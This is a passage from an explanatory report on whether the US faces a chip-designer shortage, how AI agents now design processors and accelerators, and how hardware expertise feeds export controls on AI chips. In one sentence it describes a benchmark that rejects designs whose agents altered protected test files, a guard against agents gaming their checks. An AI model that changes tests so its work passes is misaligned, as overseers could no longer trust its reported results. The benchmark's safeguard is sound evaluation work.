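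Like the 2024 forecast, this range seems to reflect uncertainty about training but not about demand. Demand is also uncertain, because about 74% of the extra workers, or 140,000, are for manufacturing, and factories often open late. If a fifth of those jobs slipped past 2030, the industry would need 28,000 fewer people by then, nearly the full width of the published range.

Design accounts for at most the remaining 26%, or about 49,000 workers, and that share probably includes other work. In *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*, Eastland and Smillie apply the 74% to unfilled jobs instead of to all the extra workers, which would put 33,000 to 41,000 of the missing workers outside manufacturing.

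The number of designers is probably well below that. Only 12,000 of the 189,000 extra workers are computer scientists, and Oxford Economics assumed that design teams have three computer scientists for every four engineers. If all 12,000 worked in design, that ratio would add 16,000 engineers, for a total of 28,000 extra designers. This is an upper limit on demand, so the shortage would be smaller still. The limit is rough because the two studies may define computer scientists differently.

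| Forecast | Workers covered | Published gap | Part that could be design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palma and colleagues, 2022 | Design engineers | 23,000 by 2030 | 23,000 |
| Oxford Economics, 2023 | Technical staff in design and manufacturing | 67,000 by 2030 | About 22,000 |
| Wiseman and colleagues, 2024 | Engineers and technicians for factories | 59,000–146,000 by 2029 | Almost none |
| *National Landscape Analysis*, 2026 | Engineers, technicians and computer scientists | 127,000–157,000 by 2030 | Under 41,000, probably far fewer |

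Large gaps can also be easier to close than they look, because people change industries. Quinn reports that Arizona expects to be short of 5,900 chip engineers and 4,200 technicians by 2030. To close both gaps, the state's chip companies would have to recruit about 5% of the engineers and 2% of the technicians in related industries there. Most of these openings are factory jobs, and retraining someone as a chip designer would take longer.

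### Other countries and the "one million workers"

BCG estimated a shortage of designers only for the United States, but it also estimated how many designers most other places had and how fast their numbers would grow. The table below applies the method BCG used for the United States to those places, assuming that each would also need 48% more designers by 2030 to keep its market share.

| Place | Designers in 2021 | Needed in 2030 | Expected in 2030 | Difference |
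|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60,000 | 89,000 | 66,000 | 23,000 short |
| Europe and Taiwan together | 18,000 | 27,000 | 20,000–23,000 | 3,000–7,000 short |
| South Korea | 7,000 | 10,000 | 8,000–9,000 | 1,000–3,000 short |
| Japan | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 1,000–2,000 short |
| Mainland China | 52,000 | 77,000 | 88,000 | 11,000 spare |

BCG projected a surplus of 11,000 designers in China because it expected the country's design workforce to grow by 6% a year, compared with 1 to 3% in Europe, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Its count of Chinese designers includes all the research staff at local fabless companies, so it is probably too high. Even a surplus of that size wouldn't guarantee that China had enough people who had taped out an advanced AI chip.

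The table also shows a flaw in the method, which counts a country's loss of market share as a shortage however many engineers that country trains. Market shares add up to 100%, so if China gains 14 percentage points by 2030, as BCG expected, other countries must lose 14 points between them.

India doesn't fit the method. It had about 35,000 designers, nearly a fifth of the world total, but its own chip companies earned almost nothing, so it had almost no market share to defend. Most of those designers must have worked for foreign companies. If those companies also wanted to expand their Indian teams by 48%, they would need another 17,000 people.

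Estimates of Europe's shortage across the whole semiconductor industry differ. SEMI expects Europe to be short of about 10,800 skilled workers a year, or 54,000 over five years. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* puts the shortage by 2030 at over 100,000 engineers in Europe and more than 200,000 in the Asia-Pacific region, which includes Taiwan, South Korea, India and China.

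The same article says SEMI forecasts that the chip industry will need a million more skilled workers worldwide by 2030. The number appears to come from the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated in 2022 that the industry, then about two million people, would need over a million more. That is a forecast of hiring, and most of those jobs would presumably be filled, but Tom's Hardware also describes it as a possible shortfall of one million. The shortages it lists for the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region add up to only about 367,000.

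The figure of one million may be too high even as a forecast of hiring. The SEMI Foundation now says the industry will need 2.6 million workers in total by 2030. If it had two million in 2021, it would need 600,000 more by then. Designers would be a small part of either increase, since BCG's 187,000 designers were about 9% of a workforce of two million.

### Employment, vacancies and layoffs since 2023

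*The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), by the staffing company AMTEC, reports that American employment in chip and electronic component manufacturing fell 8%, from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. Oxford Economics had forecast growth of 4.2% a year for the chip industry, which would have added nearly 50,000 jobs by then. Even its low forecast, which it considered unlikely, was 2.1% a year.

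This comparison is inexact because the official category includes makers of other electronic parts, and Oxford Economics had to estimate design jobs separately. Design teams may have grown while factories cut staff, especially since AI companies have been starting design teams of their own. The forecasts could also come true late, since the 2026 analysis expects hiring to speed up after 2027, when several factories increase production together. But anyone who hired or trained people in 2023 based on the forecasts would have been too early.

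Chip companies have also made large layoffs. Intel announced about 15,000 job cuts in August 2024 and thousands more in 2025, and the people it laid off in California included physical design engineers. AMD cut about 4% of its staff in November 2024. These companies were moving money between products, and an engineer who loses a job at Intel may soon find one at Nvidia. Still, it is hard to argue that designers are scarce everywhere when Intel, one of their largest employers, is laying some of them off.

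Job advertisements are poor evidence of a shortage because a company can close one team while it recruits for another. Intel, for example, posted more manufacturing jobs than any other company in Karsten and Koslosky's sample from January 2023 to April 2025, even though it laid off workers in 2024.

Counts of vacancies also vary widely. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* found 25,000 American job postings for chip engineers and technicians in 2022, twice as many as in 2021. Karsten and Koslosky found 3,441 postings in over two years, but they searched only for production jobs at companies that own factories. The SEMI Foundation announced in October 2025 that its careers website listed 90,000 openings. That equals about a quarter of all jobs in chip and component manufacturing, so the website almost certainly includes many jobs in other industries or counts some openings more than once.

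Karsten and Koslosky give a more useful figure: 5% of engineering jobs in the chip industry were unfilled in 2022. About 7% of all American jobs were vacant that year, so the chip industry's rate wasn't unusually high.

Some jobs are always vacant, even when there are enough workers. Suppose 6,000 of the 60,000 American designers change employers in a year and 3,300 newcomers join them. Companies then make 9,300 hires. If each hire takes four months, about 3,100 jobs are vacant at any time, or about 5% of all designer jobs. A 5% vacancy rate suggests a shortage only if jobs stay open much longer than usual.

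In 2023, about 7.5% of recent computer engineering graduates in the United States were unemployed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That was higher than the rate for all recent graduates, while recent electrical engineering graduates had a much lower rate. Many computer engineers look for software jobs, so their unemployment partly reflects weak hiring by software companies. These figures don't cover people with ten years of chip design experience, whom employers say they need most.

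Some people who trained for the predicted factory jobs have struggled to find work. More than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course that Arizona colleges ran with Intel and TSMC. Karsten and Koslosky report that a sizable share of the graduates surveyed were still looking for a job because employers had slowed hiring. Spending six years on two degrees is a much larger risk than taking a ten-day course.

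### What economists mean by a shortage

In economics, a shortage exists when employers want to hire more people at current pay than are willing to work for it. Normally, employers then raise pay, which attracts more workers and leads some employers to hire fewer, until the number of jobs matches the number of workers.

That can take years when training is slow. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described the problem in 1959, when American employers were complaining about a lack of engineers. If demand keeps rising and pay keeps lagging behind, jobs can stay unfilled for a long time even though the market is moving toward balance. Chip design fits this description well because designers take so long to train.

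The forecasts from BCG, Oxford Economics and McKinsey mostly ignore pay. They estimate how many people companies will want and how many will be available, without considering that a 20% raise, for example, would change both numbers. Each forecast therefore predicts the gap that would occur if employers and students didn't respond to it.

A company may also complain of a shortage because raising pay is expensive. Suppose it has 1,000 designers on $170,000, the average income that BCG reported for American design workers in 2020, and wants to hire 50 more. Nobody suitable applies at that salary, but it could fill every job at $190,000. If it then had to give its existing designers the same raise, it would spend an extra $20 million a year, or $400,000 for each new designer on top of that person's salary. The company might sensibly leave the jobs open and tell a survey that it can't find anyone,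 though an economist would say that it doesn't want more designers at that cost.

By this standard, a shortage should show up as jobs that stay open unusually long and pay that rises faster than in similar occupations. The 4.3% rise in hardware engineers' median pay doesn't suggest a general shortage, but a shortage limited to senior specialists might not show up in the median. That seems the most likely reason employers often complain of a shortage that barely appears in the statistics.

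### Who gains from a large number

Critics have doubted such claims for decades. Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer, has described a cycle, repeated several times since the Second World War, in which employers warn of a shortage of scientists and engineers, the government pays for more training or admits more foreign workers, and demand then falls as the new graduates arrive. Hal Salzman, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, and his colleagues argued in 2013 that American colleges were producing about twice as many science and engineering graduates as found jobs in those fields. The low share of engineering graduates who work in engineering supports Salzman's point, though neither he nor Teitelbaum was writing specifically about chip designers.

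Karsten and Koslosky note that the chip industry was already warning of a shortage in 1999, when its representatives told Congress they needed more visas for skilled workers. If the industry had lacked engineers for the 27 years since, engineers' pay should have risen far more than everyone else's, or companies should have trained many more of them. The industry nonetheless sees the 1999 warning as proof of how long the problem has lasted.

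The organisations behind the forecasts also had something to gain. BCG and the SIA used theirs to argue for $20 billion to $30 billion of public money, including $15 billion to $20 billion for a tax incentive for design companies. About $1 billion of the total, or 5% at most, would go to training the missing designers. BCG and the SIA also wanted the government to relax or abolish per-country limits on permanent residence. The slides that Palma and colleagues published with their report include a notice that BCG had not independently verified its data and assumptions. Consultancies often add such notices, but this one is still a reason not to treat the 23,000 as a measurement.

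Oxford Economics' study for the SIA similarly proposed keeping Optional Practical Training, reserving some H-1B visas for chip workers, and making it easier for foreign science and engineering graduates to get a green card. The 2026 analysis recommends that the government keep funding workforce programmes. One of its publishers, the SEMI Foundation, runs the National Network for Microelectronics Education, whose four regional centres may each receive up to $20 million over five years, according to TechEd Magazine.

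The forecasts could still be right. Chip companies know more than anyone else about their own hiring, and they would ask for help if they couldn't find people. But a trade association has little reason to pay for a study that might find no shortage, so the published forecasts are probably higher on average than those neutral researchers would produce.

The industry's case for a shortage is strongest for engineers with advanced degrees. At a meeting that Karsten and Koslosky's research centre held in May 2025, participants from industry and government said they worried less about technicians, whom colleges can train quickly, than about engineers with master's degrees and PhDs. Most students on those courses are foreign. Oxford Economics estimated that about 16,000 foreign engineers with American master's degrees or PhDs leave the United States each year, and that 80% of foreign master's graduates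 leave. Some choose to, but many fail to get a visa.

Oxford Economics calculated that chip companies could almost eliminate their shortage of engineers by hiring 3,900 of the foreign engineering graduates who leave the United States each year. If so, the country already trains nearly enough engineers but sends many of them away. Critics reply that a steady supply of foreign graduates lets companies avoid raising pay or training people who already live in the country. Both claims can be true, because more visas would help companies fill jobs within a year or two but would also give them less reason to hire the circuit-board engineers and new graduates they now turn down.

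Some chip design work has to go to Americans. Engineers who design chips for advanced weapons usually need a security clearance, and many clearances are open only to citizens. Employers in this field draw on the small group of Americans with advanced engineering degrees, so they could face a severe shortage even while foreign graduates of the same courses were looking for work.

Chip companies hire in booms and cut jobs in slumps, which makes the shortage harder to predict. Karsten and Koslosky write that this pattern has given the companies a reputation for instability, which drives away the experienced people they most need to keep. It also makes relying on the forecasts risky for students. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2027 because of the latest warnings will graduate in 2031, a year after the forecasts end.

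## Will AI tools reduce the need for chip designers?

AI agents can already turn a short written request into the layout of a small chip within days, and established design teams use AI to speed up parts of larger projects. Companies will very probably need fewer designers for each chip, but whether they need fewer in total depends on how many more chips they make. Junior engineers have the most to worry about, because agents are good at the work companies usually give beginners.

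### A processor in 12 hours

In March 2026 Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had designed a complete processor in 12 hours without human help. The agent worked from a 219-word document that specified a simple processor with a clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The processor had to use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use for free. The agent also had open-source layout tools and Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves.

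The agent starts by writing a design proposal and checking it one clock cycle at a time. For the multiplier, it worked through seven scenarios, such as two multiplications in a row, and raised two major concerns. It then writes RTL code and tests for each part. Once the parts pass, it joins them, runs programs on both the simulated design and Spike, and looks for differences.

In one run, the agent's design put a value in the wrong register, a small storage slot inside the processor. Processors fetch the next instruction before they finish the current one, so they have to discard it when a program jumps elsewhere. The agent wrote a script to search the recorded signals and found that its design wasn't discarding the instruction after a jump. It then proposed and applied a fix and tested again.

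When every test program passes, the agent runs the layout tools, finds the slowest paths and rewrites the RTL code to shorten them. It also completed the layout for several versions of the processor to find out which could meet the speed target. Some of these versions lost one cycle after a jump, and others lost two.

The finished design ran at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% below the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard processor test, and Krishna and colleagues compare this score to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres, so about 175,000 copies would fit in the largest area a lithography machine can expose. All the results come from simulation, using a 7-nanometre process kit that universities created for research and that no foundry manufactures.

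### AI chips designed by agents

Some engineers suspected that the models behind Design Conductor had been trained on open-source RISC-V processors. Verkor's next project is better evidence of what the agent can design, because no hardware of its kind seems to have existed. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes VerTQ, an AI accelerator that the agent designed in about 80 hours. It implements TurboQuant, a method Google had announced six weeks earlier for compressing the data a language model stores for each conversation. The agent worked out the architecture itself from a request about a page long.

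VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units and would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, less than 1% of the largest possible die. Its target clock speed was only 125 megahertz, because the agent was designing for an FPGA. Verkor had also told it to leave out all error handling. Few servers were available for simulation, so the agent tested a full language model on only 64 tokens (word fragments) of text at a time, whereas a real user might need 32,000. It still found a serious fault in its own circuit for calculating exponentials and replaced the formula with a more accurate one.

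The start-up Architect Labs announced a larger project in August 2026. Two human architects wrote a specification for an accelerator called Redwood, and the company's AI system then designed and verified it in under two weeks, including the firmware and kernels. A small version runs language models on an FPGA. The company's performance figures are projections for a Redwood chip manufactured by Samsung on an 8-nanometre process. The chip would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, at 1.9 times lower power, according to a Chinese article, 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*. Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

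In November Architect Labs published Frostbite, a processor whose basic architecture was chosen by AI agents. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), it was on average 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional core in simulations of 25 test programs. The agents had used ten of those programs to tune the design, and on the other 15 it was 3.83 times as efficient. The conventional core was a simple one that the company won't name. The agents had also written a 141-page specification, which the team deleted because many of its numbers were physically impossible.

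| Design | What people provided | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore, Verkor's processor | 219-word specification and a reference simulator | Simulation |
| VerTQ | A one-page request, the algorithm and a software version of it | Simulation, with a layout for an FPGA |
| Redwood | Full specification by two architects | Running on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | Test programs and design goals | Simulation |

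Verkor and Architect Labs sell chip design by AI, and the results in the table are their own. Running a design on an FPGA is probably a good test of its logic, but it doesn't test for the power, wiring and manufacturing problems of a custom chip.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven chip designs, written with AI help, that passed every physical check and are on their way to a foundry. Two of them won a student competition. One of the competition's circuits, for encryption, runs at 57 megahertz on the 130-nanometre process that Google and SkyWater opened to students. The students had a language model write and revise the RTL code, then used ordinary design tools to decide which revisions to accept. Mentors and professional engineers finished the other nine designs.

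### How much AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much harder test, because it is a large commercial AI chip that engineers have already measured in silicon. On three public language models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis ran its own benchmark in OpenAI's labs. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test on several leading open models.

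OpenAI credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) specifies that the nine months began with the first RTL code, after the architects had done their early work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, which is only slightly faster than the low end of the usual 18 to 36 months.

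AI probably explains only part of the time saved. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises an interview in which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that engineers gave the model components they had already optimised, and that it found settings that made them much smaller, saving weeks. OpenAI also says AI shortened the cycle of measuring and verifying the design, which may have saved more time. But Broadcom's engineers handled the silicon implementation, as they had for many earlier chips.

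The clearest measurements are for individual circuits. ServeTheHome reports a 56% improvement over a human-designed circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers, and a matrix unit with 10% less area. If matrix units filled 40% of the chip, that 10% reduction would free 4% of the chip's area, a useful saving on an expensive chip.

AI also wrote some of the chip's software. For selected parts of one language model, its kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Suppose those parts take up half the running time and become 1.6 times as fast. The whole model then takes

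0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.81

of the original time, so it runs about 23% faster. This matters for programmers who want to move into chips, because kernels are one of the easiest ways in and AI can already beat experts at some of them.

Jalapeño taped out in late 2025, so the models that helped design it are now at least a year old. OpenAI's second chip should show how much more the newer models can do.

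### How other design teams use AI

Nvidia uses AI at five stages of chip design, including arithmetic circuits, verification and layout, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The company must redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells for each new manufacturing process. A system called NVCell proposes a layout for each cell, then fixes any violations of the foundry's rules. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that this work used to take about ten people most of a year, and that NVCell could do 92% of the cells without errors in a few days on a couple of GPUs. That would leave 200 to 240 cells for people to finish.

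Dally's figures come from a user of the tool rather than a company trying to sell it, but Nvidia sells the GPUs the tool runs on. The figures also cover only one narrow task. Similarly, Google's AlphaEvolve agent simplified the code for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, according to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of the field.

The big design-tool companies now sell agents that are supposed to cover much more of the process. Synopsys has announced a platform of seven specialised agents, part of its AgentEngineer line, which should be generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence has an agent called ChipStack. Investors expect companies to buy such tools. The start-up ChipAgents raised $60 million in July, bringing its total to about $134 million (Stanciuc, 2026,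 *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*).

There is little independent evidence of how much time these products save. A fair test would give the same block to two similar teams, one with agents and one without, and compare the hours to signoff and the number of bugs that appear in silicon. That would take years and cost a lot, so customers will probably have to judge by their own projects.

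### What still needs people

Verkor estimates that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten human experts to guide its agent, according to Tom's Hardware. That is far fewer than the hundreds who usually work on a leading-edge chip. But Verkor sells the agent, and it hasn't yet taken a design of that size through a foundry.

The March version of Design Conductor made some mistakes that an experienced architect would have avoided. It read RTL code as if the lines ran one after another, and once concluded that removing lines would make the chip faster. When a design missed its speed target, the agent tried to restructure the whole processor before looking for a simpler fix. The timing reports exposed these errors only after the agent had wasted time and computing power.

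The result also depended heavily on the specification. When Verkor left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Someone had to know that this number was important and that the agent could measure it.

Krishna and colleagues say the second version, which used models released in April 2026, solved most of the problems with architecture and could write its own specifications. Only about four months separated the two projects, so any list of what agents can't do may soon be out of date. The computing for VerTQ cost 12 times as much as for the first processor. The agent could still spend 20 minutes rechecking a design to answer a simple question, and it sometimes proposed complicated RTL changes when a small fix to a layout script would have worked. It also sometimes set its goals too high, and human review had become the main bottleneck.

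Verification will be hard to hand over completely to AI. The RISC-V processor could be checked against Spike, and VerTQ against a software version of its algorithm. A company inventing a new kind of chip first has to build a reference model and decide what counts as correct. If an agent writes the design, the reference and the tests, it can make the same wrong assumption in all three. Verkor expects teams to do more verification work at the start of a project so that the agent has a reliable test to aim for.

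*AIChipBench* (2026), a test of agents that design AI accelerators, freezes each finished design and then checks it on inputs the agent hasn't seen, with resets and memory delays. It also rejects any design whose agent has changed protected files, which presumably stops agents from passing by altering the tests. However, according to the survey of AI infrastructure research, such evaluations of AI accelerators are still scarce, and most methods are largely untested on the memory systems of real AI chips.

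People also have to choose how to describe the problem. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for agents to complete 11 design tasks on FPGAs. In one, the agents wrote RTL code directly. In the other, they wrote a higher-level program, used a tool to translate it into RTL, and then edited the RTL to improve it. Designs from the second method ran 2.6 times as fast on average. The result partly supports Jason Cong, one of the researchers, who wants software developers to design hardware, but the last step still required working at the RTL level.

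Some of the work happens away from the computer. Engineers have to probe faulty chips in a lab, negotiate with foundries and memory suppliers, and decide whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on a set of masks. Agents can help prepare for these decisions, but a company will want a person to be responsible for them as long as it doesn't fully trust the agents.

### Why a tenfold speed-up isn't tenfold

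Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, and agents take over 80% of the work and do it ten times as fast. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the project takes

0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 10 = 0.28

of the original time. That is 6.7 months, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast agents could only make the project five times as fast, because the human part alone would take 4.8 months.

| Share of work agents do | Speed of agents | Extra human review | Time needed | Speed-up |
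|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10× | None | 6.7 months | 3.6× |
| 80% | 100× | None | 5.0 months | 4.8× |
| 95% | 10× | None | 3.5 months | 6.9× |
| 80% | 10× | 10% of original time | 9.1 months | 2.6× |

Giving agents a larger share of the work shortens a project more than making them faster does, but the time people spend reviewing their output can cancel much of the gain. Verkor predicts that teams will tape out the most complex chips six times as fast, in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. If agents worked ten times as fast as people, they would have to do about 93% of the work to reach that speed, even if review took no extra time.

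Agents also can't speed up the foundry. If the chip needs two manufacturing runs of four months each, the whole project in the first row takes 14.7 months instead of 32, which is 2.2 times as fast. Avoiding the second run, or respin, would save four months, more than the company would save by replacing those agents with ones ten times faster. Experienced engineers who can prevent a respin may therefore become more valuable.

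### Fewer designers or more chips?

In the version with extra review, people still do 30% of the original work. A chip that used to take 200 designers two years, or 400 designer-years, would take 120 designer-years. Companies would have to design 3.3 times as many chips to keep the same number of people employed. An extra 3.4% a year, which would close BCG's forecast gap, would take about 36 years to compound to a productivity gain that large.

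Architect Labs predicts a "designless" industry, in which software companies get custom chips without employing large design teams. Verkor expects companies to keep their experts and divide them into small groups, each taking a different chip from idea to layout. Both companies are predicting a market for their own products, and both could be right about different customers.

Lower design costs would make more chips worthwhile. Suppose a custom chip would save a robot maker $200 million over its lifetime. The company wouldn't spend $400 million to design it, but would probably spend $120 million. There may be many such chips, since the market now mostly serves products that sell in large numbers. However, some costs won't fall with the price of design work. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million, so a chip that would save its owner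 $20 million still wouldn't be worth making on that process.

Past improvements in design tools didn't reduce the need for designers. Sunil Shenoy, a former senior executive at Intel, recalls in the Chinese article on Redwood that a chip needed only one or two engineers when he started 40 years ago. The tools are vastly better now, but chips have become more complex even faster, and teams have grown. Automation didn't stop Nvidia from hiring either. While it was using AI to lay out cells, its staff grew from about 22,500 in January 2022 to about 36,000 three years later, according to its annual reports. Many of those people don't design chips, though, and the company would surely have grown in the AI boom anyway.

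AI tools may affect the need for chip designers differently from earlier tools. Earlier tools automated one step, such as synthesis, and left people with new work before and after it. An agent that can write RTL code, test it and lay out the chip could also take on much of the new work that more complex chips create. Companies may also run short of wafers, memory or packaging before they can make three times as many kinds of advanced chip.

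Over the next few years, AI tools seem more likely to increase the number of chips being designed than to reduce the need for designers, at least experienced ones. OpenAI is working on its second and third chips, Anthropic is building a team, and Roach reports that other companies have asked OpenAI how it cut its development time. If they copy its methods, they will want people who know both chips and AI tools. This prediction becomes much weaker if agents eventually let five people do the work of hundreds, because companies would then have to design dozens of times as many chips to employ the same number of designers.

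### Junior engineers

Krishna and colleagues expect senior engineers to spend much less time as "tool-jockeys" and to be valued for their judgement, with the agent doing almost everything else. New graduates now do much of the work the agent would take over, such as trying out different settings in the layout tools. Design Conductor did this for an FPGA circuit that adds and subtracts numbers. The circuit reached 896 megahertz against a target of 800, and Krishna and colleagues say it was faster than a comparable circuit from the FPGA's maker. Design Conductor also wrote 918,000 tests for the circuit, which a junior verification engineer would otherwise do.

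The best evidence on junior hiring comes from software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

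AI may not have caused all of that. The fall began when AI coding tools were still weak and software companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The study also doesn't report chip designers separately. Chip companies had already reduced graduate hiring before 2022, so a further fall wouldn't necessarily be due to AI. Still, chip design divides work the same way, with beginners doing routine coding and senior designers making the judgements, and a company already spends about a year training each graduate. If an agent can do that year's work for less, many companies will be tempted to hire fewer graduates.

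Each company would save money this way, but the industry would run out of experienced designers about ten years later. This is Kahl's hiring loop, but companies have a stronger reason not to hire newcomers. They might accept the risk if they expect AI to also replace senior designers by then.

Agents could also help graduates learn faster by showing them their mistakes sooner. A graduate with an agent could try five buffer sizes in a week, take each one through layout, and see which ones missed their timing targets. Projects would finish sooner too. If each took 28% as long as it does now, an engineer could reach a third tape-out six to nine years after starting university instead of ten to fifteen. But someone who only approves an agent's fixes may not learn to find faults without it. Graduates would benefit from debugging some designs unaided and asking employers whether junior staff still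 have a block of their own.

### AI forecasts and career plans

A student who starts university in autumn 2027 and follows the usual path would complete a third tape-out between 2037 and 2042. Several forecasters expect AI to match top human experts well before then.

The shortest timelines come from the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All the update's authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and this could happen during the student's first term.

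The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040. But he saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If full automation arrives on Erdil's median date, a student with a master's would work for seven or eight years first. At $120,000 a year, they would earn at least $840,000 before tax, enough to repay even an expensive degree. Someone who took a PhD straight after a bachelor's would finish in 2036 or 2037 and have only three or four years of full pay, after giving up about $400,000 in salary. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, AI could do the job by the time either student started work.

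These forecasts don't necessarily mean that chip designers will lose their jobs. Companies could take years to trust AI with a $400 million project, and manufacturing and lab work would still take time. The forecasters also disagree by more than a decade, and progress in chip design depends on proprietary data and tools that most AI developers lack.

The forecasts are also a weak reason to choose another office job over chip design, because AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would affect programmers, lawyers and accountants too. The forecasts do give people more reason to choose the faster routes into the field. An FPGA engineer who moves into RTL design now could work on an AI chip within a year, and an experienced verification engineer could learn to supervise agents in a few months. A new student might choose a course that includes a tape-out, look for internships early,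 and decide on a PhD only near the end of the degree, when it will be clear whether the AI Futures Project's forecast was right.

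## How can hardware expertise support AI governance?

Hardware experts can tell governments which AI chips are worth controlling, how many there are, and whether anyone can check where they are and how they are used. This work is part of compute governance, which means using control over AI chips, or information about them, to govern AI development. Since November 2026, the United States has required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. In December, Congress was considering a bill that would make businesses track the chips they export. Other ideas, such as a chip that can prove to a foreign inspector what its owner used it for, are still mostly theoretical.

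### Why governments try to control chips

80,000 Hours argues that chips are a promising point of control because frontier AI needs them, they are physical and countable, and few companies supply them. Unlike a data set or an algorithm, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds, each chip has to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered.

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second. In 100 days one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs

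10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At $30,000 each, 29,000 AI chips cost $870 million. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a data centre housing them needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, so it would be hard to hide.

Smuggling is still possible, because the chips can travel in small batches. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed reports of it, pointing out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. Each system holds 72 AI chips, so the example run would need about 400 systems, weighing about 800 tonnes. But in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

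Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, TSMC takes 70% of foundry revenue, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. A rule that a few governments agreed on could therefore cover most new AI chips. But it would not cover chips already sold, and China is building its own supply chain partly to escape such rules.

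### Setting export-control thresholds

Export controls on chips depend on a numerical threshold to separate those a company can sell freely from those that need a licence. To set it, a hardware expert has to work out which features make a chip useful for frontier AI, and which of those features a designer could cut without making the chip much less useful.

American rules rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The example chip from earlier sections does 49 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 390. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800.

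Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under US export limits. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed, slowed its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold this version in China as the A800. A year later the government dropped the limit on link speed and added one on performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that companies couldn't sell the same computing power as several smaller chips.

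Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. But it could read 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user, so the H20 could do that job up to 19% faster than the chip it replaced. The rule was based on arithmetic speed, but much of the demand was for fast memory. In April 2025 the government started requiring licences for the H20 too.

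The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, now considers a chip's memory bandwidth as well as its total processing performance (TPP). Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips. Based on AMD's published specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under the limit, so officials presumably chose the limit with that chip in mind.

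A chip architect could test a proposed threshold before it becomes law by designing, on paper, the best chip it would still allow. The performance models that architects use at work would show how well that chip would run real AI models. If it did nearly as well as the chips the threshold would ban, officials would need a different threshold.

### The rule on remote access

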